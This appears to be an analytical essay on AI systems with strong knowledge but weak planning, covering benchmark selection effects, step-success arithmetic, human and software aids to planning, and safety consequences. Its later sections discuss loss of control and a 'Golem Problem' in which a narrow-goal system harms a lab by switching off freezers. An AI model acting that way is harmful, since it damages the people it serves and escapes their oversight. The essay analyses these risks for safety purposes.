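Researchers could separate general improvement from patching by comparing old and new models on famous questions and on fresh ones of the same kind. If the error rate fell from 40% to 2% on the famous questions but only from 40% to 35% on the fresh ones, most of the apparent progress would come from patching. If both rates fell to 10%, the models would have improved more generally.

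### What a fair test needs

A good test needs new questions that stay unpublished. Each question should come in many versions, with different numbers and objects, and some versions should leave out the catch. Running each version several times would show whether a right answer was luck. The human sample should be large and resemble the general population, and people should get the same instructions as the models and enough time to read them. None of the tests described here meets all these conditions. Opper asked 10,000 people but used only one question, SimpleBench has private questions but a human sample of only nine, and Li and colleagues have careful pairs of questions but used their human raters to select them.

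A fair test also has to choose its questions before anyone sees how the models do. Otherwise it suffers from a selection effect, because failures get more attention than correct answers. People rarely share a screenshot of a chatbot correctly advising someone to drive to the car wash. A chatbot that answers ten million everyday questions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 10,000 mistakes a day, and a single funny one can make it look foolish.

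Researchers can produce the same effect deliberately. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed in order to expose weaknesses, and they warn that their results don't show how common such failures are in everyday use. If a model fails at 2% of ordinary requests, a researcher could collect about 1,000 failures from 50,000 requests and use them to build a test on which the model scores close to zero.

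The way benchmark questions are chosen also exaggerates the contrast between knowledge and everyday competence. The selection process for GPQA Diamond favoured science questions that most people outside the field had got wrong, while the one for SimpleBench favoured questions that people find easy and models find hard. Comparing the two results makes a model look more lopsided than it would on questions drawn at random from both kinds of work. A better sample of everyday competence would start with what people have to do in an ordinary week, including the dull errands that nobody posts about.

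## What a system with great knowledge and weak planning could do

In late 2025, the writer Tomas Pueyo posted a sketch of AI progress in which human ability is a circle and AI is a small, irregular blob inside it. As the blob grows, its edge stays uneven, but it eventually covers the circle and extends far beyond it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, people who expect larger models to fix everything tend to picture progress this way. An AI might always be worse at running a shop than at mathematics, but that would hardly matter once it ran shops better than any person.

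Mollick disagreed in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He thinks AI may become extremely capable and still never do quite everything people do. His main example is memory, since models don't permanently learn from the tasks they carry out. The data scientist Colin Fraser made a similar objection by redrawing the blob as a star. Its points get longer as models improve, but the gaps between them remain.

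These drawings illustrate expectations and aren't based on measurements. They differ on whether the weakest abilities improve at all. Results on formal planning and unfamiliar games both improved quickly, which favours Pueyo on this point. But Mollick also argues that many jobs require several abilities at once, so even a temporary weakness in one ability can block a whole job while it lasts.

### One weak step in ten

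Suppose a job has ten steps, all of them have to succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the job is then

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₀

On a ten-step task, a lopsided system might succeed 99% of the time at nine steps and 30% of the time at the tenth, which could be deciding what to do when a supplier goes bankrupt. A system with even abilities might succeed 90% of the time at every step.

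| | Nine steps | Tenth step | Average step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided system | 99% | 30% | 92.1% | 27% |
| Even system | 90% | 90% | 90% | 35% |

The lopsided system has the higher average but completes fewer jobs. Perfecting its nine strong steps would raise its success rate to only 30%, while improving the tenth to 99% would raise it to 90%.

The calculation allows only one attempt at each step. If someone can tell whether the tenth step worked, and a failure does no harm, the system can try again. With up to three attempts at that step, it completes the whole job 60% of the time, and with up to ten attempts, 89%. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) draws a related distinction between cases where one success is enough and cases where one failure can be catastrophic. A mathematician needs only a single correct proof and can check it easily, while a chatbot might contribute to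 someone's psychosis. Mollick's argument is strongest for jobs in which mistakes are harmful or are noticed late.

Pueyo (2026) writes in *AI in 2026* that error rates must fall close to zero before AI can chain together an unlimited number of reasoning steps. He and Mollick therefore agree that weak steps matter, and disagree mainly about how long the weaknesses will last.

One of Mollick's examples of a bottleneck is a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and software, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. This took two days instead of roughly 12 work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle these cases. The example is fairly weak because, by his own account, these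 two limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, and an email account would remove one of the limitations.

Mollick also describes bottlenecks unrelated to an AI's ability. Suppose finding a promising drug takes two years, and testing and approving it takes eight. An AI that found the drug instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight, because trials would still need patients and time to observe them. Better planning might speed up the trials a little, but it couldn't shorten a patient's five-year follow-up.

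### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. He called such a problem a reverse salient, by analogy with a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. Mollick uses the term for an AI weakness that holds back many abilities at once.

In the ten-step example, fixing the weak step raises the success rate from 27% to 90%. If twenty jobs include that step, all twenty improve together. Progress can look sudden even when the weak ability improves steadily. A company that needs 80% of jobs to succeed can't use the system until the weak step succeeds about 88% of the time, and it may then give the system all twenty jobs at about the same time.

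Mollick's main example is making slides. For over a year, models had been able to summarise a book, but they had to build the slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. In late 2025, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough at drawing text and diagrams to produce each slide as a picture. Google's NotebookLM could then turn such a summary into an attractive presentation in almost any style. The new weakness was that users couldn't yet edit the pictures.

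Fixing a weakness lets the system do a job only if no other serious weakness remains. If two of the ten steps succeed 30% of the time, the system completes about 8% of jobs. Fixing one of them raises this to 27%, which is still too low for most purposes, and fixing the other raises it to 90%. The second fix looks like a breakthrough, although both were necessary. This makes it hard to predict which improvement will matter, and Mollick advises watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. Such jumps may be uncommon, since MIT FutureTech found mostly smooth progress across thousands of work tasks.

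### A plan supplied by people

A person can take over the weak step long before anyone fixes it. Coey models this by giving each step to whoever does it better. If H_i and A_i are the chances that a person and an AI succeed at step i, together they complete the job with probability

P = max(H₁, A₁) · max(H₂, A₂) · … · max(H₁₀, A₁₀)

If a person working alone succeeds 80% of the time at each of nine steps and 95% of the time at the tenth, they would complete about 13% of these ten-step jobs.

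| | Working alone | With the person's help |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided system | 27% | 87% |
| Even system | 35% | 37% |

The person's help changes which system is more useful. It removes the lopsided system's only serious weakness but makes little difference to the even system, which is already nearly as good as the person at the tenth step. This is one reason to expect combinations of people and AI, which Toner calls "centaurs", to remain useful for a long time.

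The formula applies only if the steps are easy to separate. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy to split up this way, so either the person or the AI has to take on a whole bundle of tasks, including some it does badly. For example, if supplier problems can arise at any time, someone has to watch the shop all day. But Coey expects companies to reorganise such jobs so they can be divided, because the gains could be large.

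*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a human-written plan helps AI systems do scientific research. It gave the systems different amounts of guidance on each of 60 projects in 11 fields. In one project, about a physical system that changes over time, the full version provided the governing equation, its numerical form and the procedure for solving it. A second version gave only the type of equation and suitable kinds of method. A third gave just the goal, the data and the required outputs. The table shows scores out of 100 from August 2026, with an average over 18 combinations of model and harness.

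| Guidance | Average | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 45.8 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 40.7 | 51.6 |

(The Opus 5 figures come from a single run, and the others from three.)

Giving the systems a full procedure nearly doubled the average score, but telling them only which method to use barely helped. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these systems have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a complete procedure. When given only the method, the systems also generated and processed 59% more text than with the full procedure, and more than with no guidance.

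These results support the idea that people can supply the planning a system lacks, but they probably overstate how much of the gap is due to planning. The full procedure also contained expert knowledge, such as the right equation and settings. Few adults could have written it, so a low score without it doesn't show that the systems plan worse than an ordinary person. Even with the full procedure, the average system scored only about half the available points, so it had other weaknesses.

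### Many models checking one another

Pueyo points to a different source of help, in which many copies of a model vote on each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

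Meyerson and colleagues treated every move as a separate task and gave the model only the information it needed for that move. They collected independent answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out answers whose form suggested that the model was confused. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

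When p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of making all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The real system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using a fairly small model that didn't reason at length.

This is impressive evidence for Pueyo's claim that reliability can come from the way people organise the work. But voting is much less useful for a system that can't plan. It improves steps the model usually gets right, but because it favours the most common answer, it can make other steps less reliable. If a model gets a step right 30% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its success rate to about 3%. Voting would still help if the wrong answers were all different, because the right one could then be the most common. But if a model always treats a short distance as a reason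 to walk, it would repeat that mistake in every vote, and voting couldn't correct it.

People also chose how to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues say that finding good divisions automatically is an open problem. For many everyday jobs, working out the steps is a large part of the planning.

### Handing the plan to software

Conventional planning programs can find the steps themselves. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, combined them with language models in the following way:

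1. A language model turns a request in ordinary English into a formal problem, with objects, permitted actions, a starting situation and a goal.
2. A planning program looks for a plan.
3. If something goes wrong, the language model reads the error messages and corrects the formal problem, up to a fixed number of times.
4. The language model translates the finished plan back into English.

The table compares this arrangement with the same models answering directly on four sets of problems from PlanBench. "Mystery Blocksworld" is the block-stacking problem with its usual words replaced, and the last set disguises a delivery problem in a similar way.

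| Model and problems | Alone | With planning program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Logistics | 49.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, disguised Logistics | 7.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini, average of all four | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, average of all four | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average of all four | 97.6% | 97.8% |

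GPT-5.4's gain is very large, but its starting score is suspiciously low. Without the planning program, it averaged only 28%, far below the smaller and older GPT-5-mini. This may be because it did little reasoning before answering, and the amount of reasoning made a large difference in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it could already solve nearly all the problems. The planning program therefore helps most when a model is weak at formal planning, and the best models no longer are.

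The results were less consistent on other tasks. On the hardest Sokoban puzzles, the planning program raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. On scheduling meetings, GPT-5-mini improved from 24% to 53%, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower with the program. La Malfa and colleagues used another language model to mark the answers, and its scores for the same answers varied by as much as 12 percentage points, so small differences are unreliable.

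The trip-planning results show a more basic difficulty. GPT-5.4 scored about 5% alone and 3% with the planning program. The official answers count a day of travel as a day spent in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city the traveller was leaving. The program can't correct this misunderstanding, because it solves the problem as the model describes it. If the model's description of a trip to the car wash omits that the car has to be there, the program will return a valid plan to walk.

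Combining the model with a planning program should therefore work well when someone can state the whole problem formally, as with deliveries or factory schedules. It is less promising for planning a family's summer or running a shop with unreliable staff, where the hard part is finding out what matters and noticing when it changes. In those cases, the missing ability is partly everyday competence, which the planning program depends on the model to supply.

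When the combination works, the product people use may be good at both knowledge and planning even if the model alone is not. This is a small example of Drexler's idea that separate services can together do what no single one can.

### Less independence, but not less danger

Morris and colleagues argue that a system with very uneven abilities might lack the broad competence to carry out complicated plans by itself. It would depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, so it would arguably pose less risk of loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own aims and people can't stop it. Coey reaches a similar conclusion from the product formula, since one step far below human level is enough to make a system bad at acting independently. But he adds that people will probably design new sequences of tasks containing only steps that AI does well, and that AI could be highly independent on those.

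Weak planning gives less protection against misuse, because a person with harmful aims can supply the plan. In the ten-step example, having a person do so raises the lopsided system's success rate from 27% to 87%, whether or not the job is harmful. But Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that, if harmful projects resemble their research projects, a rough idea of the method would help much less than a detailed procedure, which most people couldn't write. The system would then be more dangerous when used by an expert than by a beginner. Coey also worries about a model that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging a user's intentions, since it might not recognise whom it was helping.

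Accidents could become more likely too. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that follows orders. A system with superhuman skill at coding or science but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, and could do serious damage without having any aims of its own. If told to cut a laboratory's electricity bill, for example, it might switch off the freezers.

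Weak planning is also less reassuring about loss of control if the system can get a plan from somewhere else. A model that can run programs could use planning software, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding tools for one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such software wouldn't fix poor everyday judgement, so some obstacles to acting alone would remain. But a safety test of the model without tools could miss much of what it can do with them.

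### What an average hides from users and regulators

A company choosing between the two systems in the ten-step example might pick the lopsided one for its higher average, and then find it completes fewer jobs without supervision. A regulator who looked only at each system's weakest step would see the lopsided system's 30% and judge it much less capable than the even system, although it is far more capable when used by someone who can do that step for it.

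Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking both a system's peaks and its general floor, the level it reaches across all abilities. Their jaggedness profile is meant to show both. In January 2026, they observed that the leading laboratories' safety frameworks focused on dangerous peaks, such as skill at cyberattacks. They also consider a rising floor an important warning sign, because a complex attack requires reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together. But anyone who tracked only the floor could miss a sudden peak.

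Coey makes a stronger objection to judging AI by its worst performance. If its abilities are very uneven, the weakest one reaches human level long after the others have passed it. In the earlier example where general ability raised knowledge three times as fast as planning, the system's knowledge score was 130 by the time its planning score reached an ordinary adult's 50. A government that took the system seriously only once it could plan competently would have waited until its knowledge was far beyond the best human's score of 100.

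Individual users face the opposite danger of overestimating a model. Someone who sees it solve a hard chemistry problem may assume it can also handle a simple errand, as a human chemist could. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers show users where a model is weak, or train it to warn them and recommend a more suitable model. They acknowledge that this information might confuse people.

### How long the weakness would last

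Any safety benefit from weak planning lasts only as long as the weakness, and companies have a strong incentive to fix it. Mollick observes that AI labs focus on bottlenecks, and he thinks models improved rapidly at mathematics once it became an obvious one. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how short-lived a weakness can be, and a better harness can sometimes reduce a weakness without retraining.

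If planning is a reverse salient, a weak component that holds back the whole system, fixing it would have more sudden effects than an ordinary improvement. A system that already had the knowledge for many dangerous projects, but couldn't organise them, would become able to carry out many of them at about the same time. Mollick expects little warning when a laboratory breaks through a bottleneck. Developers who rely on weak planning as a safeguard would therefore have to retest planning with every new model and every major change to its tools.

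Some weaknesses may be harder to remove. Mollick thinks permanent memory could be one, despite companies' efforts to develop it, and everyday competence may improve slowly because it consists of many small skills. Toner argues that if progress is uneven, people who want to use AI for safety research or for defence against cyberattacks and biological threats should push these uses forward now instead of waiting for models to get better at everything, because these abilities could otherwise lag.
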